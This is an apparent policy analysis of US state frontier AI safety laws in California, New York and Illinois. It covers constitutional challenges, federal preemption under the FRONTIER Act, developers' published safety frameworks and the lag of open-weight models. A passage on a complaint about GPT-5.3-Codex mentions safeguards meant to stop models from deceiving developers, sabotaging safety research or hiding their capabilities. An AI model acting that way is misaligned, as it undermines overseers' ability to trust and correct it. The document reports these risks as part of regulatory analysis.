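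Businesses came to read *Healy* as a nearly automatic ban on state laws with large effects elsewhere, but the Supreme Court rejected that reading in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). California voters had banned the sale of pork from the offspring of sows kept in very small pens. Almost all the pork eaten in California comes from other states, so farmers in Iowa would have to rebuild their barns to keep selling there. None of the nine justices treated such effects as enough to invalidate a law. The Court explained that *Healy* and similar cases involved states that had deliberately interfered with price competition elsewhere.

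The pork producers lost five to four, and the justices disagreed about the *Pike* balancing test. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, in the majority, thought the burden was substantial but that judges could not weigh it against a moral interest in the treatment of animals. Six other justices wanted to keep the test, so a developer can still use it to challenge a state AI law.

### California's reports and Illinois's audit

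*Healy* is now a weak basis for challenging SB 53. The California law sets no prices, and when it applies to a laboratory in San Francisco, it regulates conduct inside the state. A company outside California would have a better case if, for example, it were a large developer that trained a frontier model in Seattle and used it only in its own offices there. SB 53 has no territorial clause, and it requires a large developer's framework to cover internal use. The developer could argue that California was directly regulating activity with no connection to the state, and that *Ross* distinguished such laws from the pork rule.

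California would argue that its courts presume that state laws do not apply to conduct outside California, so they would probably not apply SB 53 to the Seattle company. Even if they did, a federal court could block that one application and leave the law in force for everyone else.

Illinois's law is harder to defend because it requires an audit. From 2028, an outside auditor will have to check procedures that a large developer may carry out entirely in California. The most useful precedent for the developer is *Legato Vapors v. Cook* (2017), from the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin. Indiana had set detailed rules for companies that sold e-cigarette liquids there, including how they designed and cleaned their factories and which security firms they hired. The court held that Indiana could not directly regulate factories in other states, even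 to protect its own consumers.

Illinois could reply that the pork law also governed what happened on farms in other states, and the Supreme Court allowed it as a condition on sales in California. The comparison would be good if a court read the audit as a condition on offering a frontier model to people in Illinois, but less persuasive for the parts of the audit that concern models a developer does not release. The Seventh Circuit decided *Legato* six years before *Ross* and might decide it differently today. Illinois probably has the better argument against a company that sells its models there, but the audit is still the most vulnerable duty in the three laws.

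Under *Pike*, the first issue is cost. The pork producers estimated that California's rule would raise farms' production costs by 9.2 percent. For a developer with annual costs of $500 million, the same percentage increase would be $46 million a year. Publishing a framework, filing reports and hiring an auditor would almost certainly cost much less.

A developer could argue instead that the laws' benefits are too small to justify even a modest burden. It could say that California requires reports but doesn't limit how dangerous a model may be, and that Illinois gains little from requiring a second framework that repeats California's. The states would reply that their residents would be among the victims of a catastrophe, and that judges usually defer to legislatures on safety. Illinois could add that no other state requires an audit. These interests are weightier than the one in Pike v. Bruce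 Church, which was the reputation of Arizona's melons, and a court seems unlikely to find the burden clearly excessive.

The balance could change if many states passed conflicting laws. In *Bibb v. Navajo Freight Lines* (1959), the Supreme Court struck down an Illinois law that required trucks to use curved mudguards, because Arkansas required straight ones and a truck could not legally drive through both states without changing its mudguards. The frontier AI laws don't conflict in this way. A developer that reports an incident within 72 hours, as New York and Illinois require, also meets California's 15-day deadline. But if one state required developers to publish details that another ordered them to keep secret, a challenge based on *Bibb* would be a serious threat.

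### Can a state make a developer write about catastrophic risk?

The First Amendment restricts laws that compel speech as well as laws that forbid it. But under *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), a state may require a business to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about its services, as long as the rule is reasonable and not unduly burdensome. A state that compels other kinds of speech often has to show that its law is narrowly tailored to serve a compelling interest.

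Most of the transparency report in SB 53 looks like ordinary product information, such as a model's release date and intended uses, but the framework requires a developer to explain how it judges the danger of mass casualties. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit considered a California law that made social media companies report how they defined and handled hate speech, extremism and other categories of content. It held that the law probably violated the First Amendment because it forced the companies to express views on contested subjects. A developer could make the same argument against SB 53, since experts disagree about whether AI poses catastrophic risks at all.

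California's best reply is that SB 53 requires a company to disclose information about its own product and procedures. The company chooses its own thresholds, and if it considers the risk negligible, it may publish that opinion and its reasons. Companies send incident reports and summaries of internal risk to a state agency in confidence, much as companies in many industries file accident reports. Because the framework is published, it seems more exposed to a First Amendment challenge than the incident reports.

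The same arguments apply to the framework in SB 315. Illinois can compare its audit requirement to the financial audits that public companies have had to publish for decades. A developer would object that accountants follow settled standards, while an AI auditor might have to make contestable judgments about risk. But checking whether a company followed its own written procedures leaves less room for such judgments than checking whether its model is safe.

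### When a state law touches foreign policy

State laws must also give way when they interfere with the federal government's conduct of foreign affairs. In *Crosby v. National Foreign Trade Council* (2000), the Supreme Court struck down a Massachusetts law that discouraged state agencies from buying from companies that did business in Burma. Three months after Massachusetts passed the law, Congress passed its own sanctions on Burma and gave the president discretion to adjust them, and the state law undermined that discretion.

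To use *Crosby* against SB 53 or SB 315, a developer would have to name a federal statute that the state law obstructs. Federal export controls are one candidate, because they give the government power over which technology reaches China. But a report about a model's safety doesn't send the model abroad or prevent the government from restricting its export. Both laws also let developers redact information that bears on national security.

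*American Insurance Association v. Garamendi* (2003) is closer to the AI laws because it concerned compulsory disclosure. California had ordered insurers to publish information about policies they or their affiliates had sold in Europe between 1920 and 1945, so that Holocaust survivors and their heirs could make claims. The president had agreed with Germany to encourage settlement through a voluntary international commission. The Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that California's law conflicted with that policy.

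If a president agreed with China that developers in both countries would report failures of control only through a confidential government channel, a developer could cite *Garamendi* against the public parts of the state laws. Without such an agreement, the states have the stronger position. In *Barclays Bank v. Franchise Tax Board* (1994), the Supreme Court upheld California's method of taxing multinational companies over the objections of foreign governments and federal officials. The Court reasoned that executive policy statements without the force of law could not invalidate the state's tax. For the same reason, a general preference in Washington for lighter AI regulation would not invalidate state AI laws.

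### What the president can do without Congress

On July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a Republican budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). President Donald Trump continued to call for a single federal standard, and on December 11 he signed Executive Order 14365.

The order directed the attorney general to form an AI Litigation Task Force with the "sole responsibility" of challenging state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). It also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of the money in a federal program to expand broadband access. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reported that the whole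 program is worth $42.5 billion and that Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, had threatened to sue over the order.

An executive order cannot preempt a state law by itself. Under the Supremacy Clause, the US Constitution, federal statutes and treaties override state law. An executive order is an instruction from the president to federal agencies, and it binds other people only if Congress or the Constitution gave the president that power. The Supreme Court applied this principle in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer* (1952), when it stopped President Truman from seizing steel mills by executive order. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), it held that a memorandum from President George W. Bush could not make Texas courts obey a ruling of the International Court of Justice.

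No statute lets the president cancel state AI laws, as Alan Butler, head of the civil liberties group Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), argued within days of the order. The task force can sue a state, but it needs a legal basis, and for the frontier laws that would probably be one of the constitutional doctrines above.

The broadband condition is open to a separate challenge because the Constitution gives Congress control over federal spending. In *City and County of San Francisco v. Trump* (2018), the Ninth Circuit held that the president could not withhold grants from cities over their immigration policies without authority from Congress. California could make a similar argument if it lost broadband money because of SB 53. The administration would have to show that the broadband statute allowed the condition.

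The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has tried another approach. On July 1, 2026, it voted 2 to 0 to seek comments on a draft policy statement about state AI laws. According to Broadband Breakfast, the FTC claimed in the draft that a law like Colorado's AI Act is "impliedly preempted" to the extent that it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme. Federal regulations can override state law when Congress has authorized them, but a policy statement only sets out the agency's view. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the Supreme Court gave no weight to the Food and Drug Administration's claim, in the preamble to a rule, that federal drug labeling preempted state injury lawsuits. The FTC's theory would also be hard to apply to the frontier laws, because a developer can publish a framework and report an incident without deceiving any consumer.

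### The campaigns against Colorado and Utah

The administration's first major court fight over a state AI law was in Colorado. Unlike the frontier laws, the state's 2024 AI Act dealt mainly with discrimination by AI systems in decisions such as hiring and lending. Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, and the Justice Department both sued over it. On May 14, 2026, before any court had ruled on the suits, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement based on notifying the people affected. EPIC complained that the new version dropped many safety and testing requirements.

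The lawsuits may have sped up the rewrite, but Colorado's legislators had postponed the original act before anyone sued. No judge decided whether the act was constitutional, so the lawsuits set no precedent for or against SB 53.

In Utah, the White House intervened against a bill before the legislature had passed it. HB 286, by Republican representative Doug Fiefia, would have used almost the same computing and revenue thresholds as the three enacted laws. According to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), large developers would have had to publish a safety plan and report safety incidents within 15 days. They would also have had to publish a child protection plan if they had a chatbot that reached a million monthly users and that minors might foreseeably use. Employees who exposed problems would have gained a right to sue.

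Utah's HB 286 passed a House committee without a dissenting vote. On February 12, 2026, the White House wrote to the majority leader of the Utah Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable". The bill then died in the Senate. The letter had no legal force, but Utah's Republican legislature had political reasons to take it seriously. Fiefia defeated a sitting state senator in the June primary by 69.5 percent to 30.5 percent and plans to bring the proposal back.

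The administration has preferred voluntary commitments at the federal level too. On September 29, 2026, Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. NDTV Profit named the companies as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). It carries no legal penalty for companies that break it and does not preempt any state law, but the administration can cite it to argue that state audits are unnecessary.

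### The discussion draft and the FRONTIER Act

Unlike the president, Congress can regulate interstate commerce and override state laws on the subject. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, have written the leading proposals to do so for frontier AI. They published a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act on June 4, 2026, and introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, on July 23.

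The June draft would have imposed a three-year preemption of state laws "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported. States could still have regulated how people use AI. According to a document from Trahan's office, the draft would "federalize" the frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois, although its text did not distinguish federalizing a law from preempting it. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) likewise concluded that the draft could preempt all three.

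On June 16, 203 state legislators from 42 states objected in a letter warning that technology companies would use the preemption clause in court against other state laws. Their concern was reasonable, because a model's development is hard to separate from its use. If a state forbade chatbots from encouraging self-harm, a company could argue that it had to retrain its model to comply, and that the law therefore regulated development.

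Obernolte and Trahan then divided the package. The safety rules for the most capable models went into the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which supplies the text for one part of the draft, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that eleven bills with most of the draft's other provisions passed the House Science Committee in July.

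Section 9(b) of the bill, in the copy published as the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), provides that no state may "adopt or enforce" a law that imposes "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three subject areas:

- what developers disclose about catastrophic risks, including their policies, their test results and the capabilities of their models;
- outside audits and verification of how developers manage those risks;
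- reports to government about safety and security incidents.

These areas cover nearly everything in the three state laws. The second area also includes some registration requirements, so it might displace the disclosure statements that New York and Illinois require. The sponsors clearly intend the clause to apply to these laws, as the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as examples.

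The word "new" could still cause a dispute. California might argue that duties in force since January 2026 were not new when Congress acted. A developer would answer that "enforce" makes sense only if the clause applies to existing laws. The sponsors' summary supports the developer's reading, but judges who rely strictly on a statute's text might give it little weight.

Section 9 would still let states enforce general laws that don't target AI developers, protect minors, regulate businesses that use AI, and set rules for their own purchases. A person injured by an AI system could probably still sue the developer for negligence. The whistleblower protections in California and Illinois would probably survive, since they concern what employees may report, and Section 9 covers disclosures by developers. Those protections would matter more than before, because the June draft had federal whistleblower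 protections, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, but Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* found none in the bill that followed.

It is also uncertain whether the bill would preempt state rules for models trained with less computing power. The bill's duties apply only to models above 10^26 operations, but Section 9 applies to the developer of any "AI model". If a state lowered its threshold to cover more efficient models, a court might hold that Section 9 preempts the change, even though no federal duty applied to those models. The state could reply that the bill defines catastrophic risk only in terms of frontier models. That argument would help the state defend disclosure and audit requirements, but would help less with incident reporting, which Section 9 describes more broadly.

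### What the federal bill would put in place of state law

The FRONTIER Act would replace the state duties with federal ones, some of them stricter. A developer would have to report any loss of control of a frontier model to the Commerce Department within 72 hours, even if it caused none of the injuries that trigger a report under the state laws. The bill does not define loss of control either, so companies could still disagree about when it had occurred.

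Under the bill, a company would be a large developer if, over the preceding 36 months, it and its affiliates had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. This would cover some fast-growing companies that have not reached the states' $500 million revenue threshold, but not a company with no revenue. Large developers would need a yearly compliance audit, as in Illinois. The largest would also have to hire a federally licensed organization to assess whether their safeguards were adequate.

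Most violations would carry a penalty of up to $1 million each, and every day a violation continued would count as another violation. A developer that let a violation run for 30 days could owe $30 million, ten times the maximum for a single repeat violation in New York or Illinois. State attorneys general could opt in to receive incident reports and sue for the federal penalties. But if the US attorney general sued over the same violations, the state's case would have to wait.

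A state would therefore exchange its own law for stronger duties that depend more on the federal government. The Commerce Department would write the minimum requirements for frameworks and could raise the thresholds for coverage. An administration that disliked the federal law could enforce it weakly, and states could not make up for this with their own rules.

The bill could also leave a temporary gap in incident reporting. The Commerce Department would have 180 days to set up its reporting system, but Section 9 has no delayed start date. On a plain reading, California would have to stop enforcing its reporting duty as soon as the bill became law, up to six months before a federal office was ready to receive reports.

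### A federal minimum instead of a ceiling

On November 19, 2026, after Democrats won the midterm elections, Trahan published a summary of a revised bill that would change Section 9 to floor preemption, in which federal law sets a minimum and stricter state laws remain valid. The federal minimum wage works the same way, so California can set a higher one. Trahan promised the full text later, in an announcement carried by Targeted News Service.

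| | June discussion draft | FRONTIER Act as introduced | November proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| State laws displaced | Laws specifically regulating the development of AI models | New substantive obligations on AI developers in the three subject areas | Laws less protective than the federal bill |
| Duration | Three years unless Congress renews it | No expiry date | Not yet published |
| Effect on the three frontier laws | "Federalized", according to Trahan's office | Most duties displaced | Stricter duties survive |

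Legislators sometimes confuse these versions. On December 1, Fiefia criticized a three-year preemption clause in the FRONTIER Act, saying, "Three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). That clause comes from the June draft. The preemption in the July bill covers fewer subjects but would last until Congress repealed it.

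Under a federal floor, someone would have to decide which laws are more protective. California's 15-day deadline for incident reports is weaker than the bill's 72-hour deadline, but its whistleblower protections are stronger than anything in the July text. If courts compared the laws as a whole, they might uphold or set aside all of SB 53. If they compared each provision, California would lose its deadline and keep its whistleblower rules. The second approach would preserve more state protections, but companies would need legal advice on which parts of each law still applied.

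A court might also find the Illinois audit no more protective than the federal bill's, since both would be required every year. But Illinois could argue that its audit adds protection because a state attorney general can act on the findings if federal officials do nothing.

Congress could also preempt fewer state laws. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, released a draft in March 2026 that would displace state laws only where they conflict with it, according to Mondaq's *Congress Takes Aim At AI*. Most state duties on frontier AI developers would probably survive under that draft, because a company can usually publish one report for a state and another for the federal government.

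### One national rule or several state laws

Supporters of a national rule point to the number of state proposals. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. Its chief economist estimated that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. But about $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue he expects from faster AI adoption, and Broadband Breakfast points out that the estimate rests on the association's own assumptions.

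These figures include laws on every AI subject, but only three states have enacted a frontier law of this kind. CCIA's chief executive, Matt Schruers, argued at the December 1 debate that inconsistent rules are especially costly for small businesses. That may be true of rules on chatbots or age verification, but small businesses don't train frontier models.

A better argument for national rules on frontier models is that a developer usually releases the same model in every state, and a catastrophe would not stop at a state border. The federal government also has intelligence agencies and weapons experts that no state can match. Scott Peters, a California Democrat who supports the FRONTIER Act, said he prefers uniform standards to a "fifty-state patchwork" (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*). Even Fiefia, who opposes broad preemption, told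 the December panel that the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines.

Fiefia defends state laws because Congress has not acted. He argued that states can test different approaches and give Congress examples to build on. The FRONTIER Act partly supports his argument, because it takes its computing threshold and much of its definition of catastrophic risk from the state laws. Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, objected to the June draft because it would have turned a minimum standard into a maximum and kept states from responding to new harms.

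The two sides are closer on frontier models than on AI in general. Butler, who opposes preemption by the president, would accept a common national standard if Congress matched the strongest state protections. Schruers told the same panel that the goal was a harmonized national approach, not preemption itself. They disagree about what should happen if the federal standard is weak. States could pass stricter laws if the standard were a floor, but under a ceiling, companies and the public would have to wait for Congress to strengthen it.

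California's SB 53 already includes a way to reduce duplication with federal rules while keeping the state law in force. The state's Office of Emergency Services can designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose incident-reporting standards are substantially equivalent to California's, or stricter. A developer can then declare that it will follow the federal standard instead. If it fails to follow that standard, it violates SB 53.

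The FRONTIER Act's reporting rules, as introduced, would probably qualify because they set a shorter deadline and cover more incidents. Under a federal floor, California could use this clause to let companies file one report. The clause does not extend to frameworks or transparency reports, so developers would still have to meet both governments' requirements for those.

### The prospects in Congress

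LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) listed the bill in September as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. That month, Obernolte said he hoped for a hearing in November and said the separate bills could be combined for a floor vote in December. The combined bill could also restore the broader preemption from the June draft.

The election changed the bargaining by giving Democrats control over which bills reach a vote in Congress. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, put the incoming Democratic majorities at no less than 259 to 173 in the House and at 56 to 44 in the Senate. Democrats will still need some Republican support to pass the FRONTIER Act over a Senate filibuster, which takes 60 votes to end. Overriding a presidential veto would take 67 senators and, if every member voted, 290 representatives.

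The president can't get a preemption law through the new Congress without Democratic votes. In *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* (2026), Jung argued before the election that preemption would require a bipartisan compromise. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports support in both parties for frontier safety rules, but describes the scope and timing of any law as uncertain under divided government. At the December debate, Butler did not expect a bill to become law within a year, and Fiefia was not confident that Congress could pass a comprehensive one in that time.

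If Congress does not pass H.R. 9925 before its term ends on January 3, 2027, the bill will expire and its sponsors will have to introduce it again. The New York and Illinois laws take effect on January 1, 2027.

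## Do state rules change what developers do elsewhere?

A local rule can change what companies do in places where nobody can enforce it. The European Union required new phones to charge through a USB-C port from the end of 2024, and Apple switched the iPhone to USB-C worldwide in 2023 instead of making a separate model for Europe. Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, calls this the Brussels effect. In her 2020 book of that name, she calls the effect de facto when companies follow one market's rule everywhere because that is easier than running two systems, and de jure when other governments copy the rule into their own law.

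A US state can have the same influence. California set tighter limits on car exhaust than the federal government did. Other states adopted those limits, and carmakers built cars to California's standard for buyers well outside the state. The political scientist David Vogel named this the California effect in 1995. If the frontier AI laws spread in the same way, it would matter less that a state can rarely collect a fine from a company in Paris or Hangzhou.

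### Bradford's five conditions

Bradford argues that companies adopt a rule worldwide when five conditions hold. The place that makes the rule must have a large market, the capacity to enforce its rules and a preference for strict ones. The rule must apply to something that can't easily leave, such as consumers, and companies must be unable to split their product or production by market cheaply.

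California, New York and Illinois have large enough markets that their rules could influence what developers do elsewhere. Together they account for about a quarter of the US economy, and California's economy alone produced about $4.1 trillion in 2024, slightly more than Japan's. The European Union's economy is still about two and a half times as large as the three states' combined.

States' capacity to enforce their rules is less certain. California sends incident reports to its Office of Emergency Services, which mostly deals with wildfires and earthquakes. Early in 2026 the office had not yet released its official reporting system and was giving out contact details in the meantime, according to Mondaq's guide for company lawyers, *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence*. Attorney General Rob Bonta is building up his staff's expertise through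 a program on AI oversight and accountability, according to a Reuters interview cited in Mediafax's *California înființează un departament de supraveghere a inteligenței artificiale*. California can fine a developer at most $1 million per violation, which is small for large companies. A developer with $5 billion in annual revenue takes in that much in less than two hours.

The laws are weakest on strictness. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) compared SB 53 with ten principles of AI governance and found only partial or vague alignment. It concluded that the law provides "disclosure of intent" where the principles call for verified compliance. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, said in Bloomberg Law's *AI Companies Wrestle With Compliance of California Safety Law* (2025) that the companies covered were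 "basically already doing these things". SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed, was harsher. As the Future of Privacy Forum noted, it would have allowed penalties of up to 10 percent of the cost of computing for a first violation and 30 percent for later ones. On a training run that cost $140 million, the first penalty could have reached $14 million.

This pattern holds beyond California. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine state, international and company approaches by the think tank CSIS, found that the most demanding state proposals failed while modest ones that matched industry practice became law. A rule that copies what the leading companies already do changes little as it spreads, except at companies that were not already doing it.

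Whether a developer can escape a state's law depends on how the state wrote it. A developer can escape New York's act only by giving up its customers there, not by moving its headquarters. In this respect the act resembles the consumer rules Bradford had in mind. California's act applies most clearly to companies based in the state, and those companies could move.

Some parts of frontier AI are hard to vary by market, and others are easy. A developer trains a model once, so its safety training applies wherever the model is used, and anyone in the world can read a published framework. But the servers that provide access to a model can refuse requests based on where they come from. According to Mediafax, xAI said in January 2026 that it was blocking users from making sexualized images of real people in places where such images are illegal. CSIS reported that a federal export control directive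 issued in June cut off people who were not US citizens from two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable. Apple changed the iPhone's charging port worldwide, but in 2024 it opened the phone to rival app stores in Europe and not in the United States.

Some duties in the state laws therefore have more effect elsewhere than others. Anyone can read the frameworks and transparency reports, and the tests a developer runs before a worldwide release cover the same model that people use everywhere. Incident reports and summaries of internal risk are confidential, so a regulator in Texas or Brazil sees them only if somebody passes them on.

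### What developers have published since January 2026

Most of the leading developers had a safety framework before California required one. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) collects every public version of twelve developers' frameworks. All twelve had published at least a draft by February 2025, seven months before Newsom signed SB 53. Many did so after the May 2024 AI summit in Seoul, where companies promised governments that they would.

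| Developer | Country | First framework | New version or document since SB 53 took effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | United States | February 2025 | None listed |
| Anthropic | United States | September 2023 | Several, the latest in July 2026 |
| Cohere | Canada | February 2025 | None listed |
| G42 | United Arab Emirates | February 2025 | None listed |
| Google DeepMind | United Kingdom (owned by Google) | May 2024 | April 2026 |
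| Magic | United States | July 2024 | None listed |
| Meta | United States | February 2025 | April 2026 |
| Microsoft | United States | February 2025 | February 2026 |
| Naver | South Korea | June 2024 | July 2026 |
| Nvidia | United States | February 2025 | None listed |
| OpenAI | United States | December 2023 | May 2026 |
| xAI | United States | February 2025 (draft) | June 2026 |

SB 53 requires a large developer to review its framework every year but to update it only "as appropriate", so an old framework does not in itself breach the act. A company that has never trained a frontier model has no obligations under the act.

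The law's clearest effect is a new kind of document, written for regulators. Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework on December 19, 2025, and was the first major developer to detail its compliance plans, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). Eleven days later, xAI replaced its risk management framework with one whose title uses the statute's term, "frontier artificial intelligence". OpenAI (2026) followed on May 28. Anthropic and OpenAI both kept their older policies. Anthropic describes its older policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, as voluntary and as an account of what best practice should be, even where that differs from the law.

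These documents apply to models wherever they are used. Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation TFAIA SB 53* (2025) says SB 53 requires a framework that covers "the large frontier developer's frontier models", with no exception for models used outside California. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers every model that meets either California's definition or the European Union's, and its introduction sets no regional limit. Users in Brazil and Los Angeles therefore get a model that has gone through the same assessment, though OpenAI says it adapts its safeguards to how it distributes a model.

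California and Europe have both influenced what developers publish. OpenAI's document also serves as the public summary of the framework required under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. It has a section on harmful manipulation, such as election interference, a risk that the European code covers but California's definition of catastrophic risk does not. Anthropic added the same category to its compliance framework in March 2026, according to the changelog that Zhu reproduced. CSIS judged that the European rules cover more models and a wider set of harms than any current state law. When a developer writes one document for both, the European requirements are often more demanding.

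There is little evidence that SB 53 has changed what foreign developers do. Three of the twelve developers, Cohere, G42 and Naver, are foreign companies without an American parent. Cohere and G42 published their frameworks before SB 53 became law, and Zhu's list has no later version from either. Naver revised its framework in July 2026, but South Korea's AI law, which took effect that January, is a likelier reason. No Chinese company is on the list. Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institute, published a risk framework in July 2025, also before SB 53 passed.

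It is harder to tell whether the law has changed developers' conduct as well as their paperwork. Anthropic argued that SB 53 would stop developers from quietly abandoning their commitments as models become more capable. Zhu tested a similar claim by checking how many changes to a framework's commitments a reader could fully identify from the company's own account of the revision. The share that a reader could not fully identify was 60 percent across three revisions completed before 2026 and 67 percent across five completed afterwards. These figures show no improvement, but eight revisions are too few to establish that the law made no difference, and language models did much of the coding.

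Zhu also found no explanation for xAI's June 2026 revision, which changed 44 commitments and weakened, removed or relocated 24 of them. SB 53 requires a published justification for material changes. Zhu did not accuse xAI of breaking this rule, and the company may have published a justification that Zhu did not find. An attorney general could still write to xAI to ask for one.

### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

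The first public accusation under SB 53 came within six weeks of the law taking effect. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, and classed it as a "high" cybersecurity risk, the first of its models to reach that level. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, then alleged that OpenAI had violated SB 53 by breaking its own safety framework. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, reported both sides for Fortune.

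OpenAI's Preparedness Framework called for extra safeguards on models with high cybersecurity risk, to prevent them from deceiving their developers, sabotaging safety research or hiding their capabilities. The Midas Project said OpenAI appeared to have released GPT-5.3-Codex without these safeguards. OpenAI replied that they were necessary only if a model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex did not have it. OpenAI conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and pointed to a clarification in the safety report published with the model. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and did not find them ambiguous.

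The factual part of the defense is also uncertain. OpenAI acknowledged that it has no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relies on substitute tests and its staff's judgment. A court would have to decide what the framework meant and then whether the company had reasonably concluded that the model fell outside it. Neither question has an obvious answer. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) had already warned that what counts as a violation of a company's own framework "remains legally unclear".

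The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. By early December 2026, California had announced no penalty under SB 53 for this or any other release.

OpenAI has since made the same complaint harder to bring again. In May it published a new document as its framework under SB 53, but the disputed promise was in the older Preparedness Framework. If OpenAI departed from the older document now, it could argue that it had broken only a voluntary policy. The state might answer that the new document describes the two as working together, or that OpenAI had made a misleading statement about its safeguards, which SB 53 forbids separately.

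### Do three similar laws make a national standard?

Law firms have told their clients that state rules affect what developers do elsewhere. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) concludes that the three states have created "essentially a national framework", and Davis Wright Tremaine reasons that developers will run the same models in those states and everywhere else. This is sound advice for a compliance department, because a company can run a single program with one framework that satisfies all three laws and the shortest of their deadlines for reporting incidents.

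Calling the three state acts a national standard overstates their legal effect. Only California's is in force so far. A national standard would also give someone in each state the power to enforce it, but Ohio's attorney general, for example, has no power under these acts to respond if a developer breaks its framework. Crowell & Moring goes further, writing that the laws effectively reach "any major frontier developer in the world" whose models people in the three states can use. That overlooks the questions of jurisdiction and computing thresholds that keep Mistral and DeepSeek largely out of reach.

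The firm also describes OpenAI's May framework as designed to align with the three states' requirements, but the framework's introduction names the laws of California and the European Union and not those of New York or Illinois. Developers may be writing their frameworks more to meet California and EU law than to meet the laws of all three states.

Other legislatures may also copy the laws. CSIS lists similar bills in Michigan and Massachusetts. OpenAI, which endorsed the Illinois bill, calls the process "reverse federalism", in which states pass matching laws until they amount to a national rule. In June 2026 it proposed that Congress write the three state laws into federal law, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*. Bradford describes the same behavior among companies that export to Europe, which want their competitors at home to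 meet the rules they have already paid to meet.

Developers that promote a rule in this way also have a say in its contents. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, Lehane (2026), OpenAI's head of global affairs, set out the company's position that states should align on frameworks, incident reports and independent audits, avoid "policy creep", and leave technical reviews and major national security risks to federal experts. He has a point about federal expertise, but a state that wanted to test models itself, or to set a limit on risk, would lose the developer support that made the other laws easy to copy. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, said in Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026) that the act would make a good national standard. He also said that audit requirements might return under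 the next governor, and that it was too soon to judge whether the law works.

### Open-weight models and the yearly audit

State rules do not change what developers do if they have no reason to care about the states that made them. Many of these developers publish open-weight models. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, estimates that the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by about four months. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, put the lag at four to seven months for two Chinese models, but it measured only cybersecurity tasks, and a model's lag can vary widely between kinds of work.

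With a lag of this length, a comparable open-weight model can be public before an annual audit covers the original model. Suppose a developer in Illinois has its audit every January and releases a new model in February 2028. A comparable open-weight model would be public by June if the lag is four months, or by September if it is seven. The first audit to cover the original model would be due in January 2029, and the developer would then have another 30 days to publish a summary.

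That example is close to the worst case, because the release falls just after an audit. The open-weight model arrives before the next audit if the gap between the original's release and that audit is longer than the lag. If releases are spread evenly over the year, this happens for two thirds of them with a four-month lag and five twelfths with a seven-month lag.

The audit can still show that the first company neglected its own procedures, and the company can then correct them. But the audit comes too late to help contain a capability that others have since published. Nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded, and anyone who has them can train the safeguards away. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) rated twenty ways to govern models in use and found that such retraining defeats the controls built into a model, though controls on an outside platform can survive. A user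 who runs the model on private hardware may not be using any platform.

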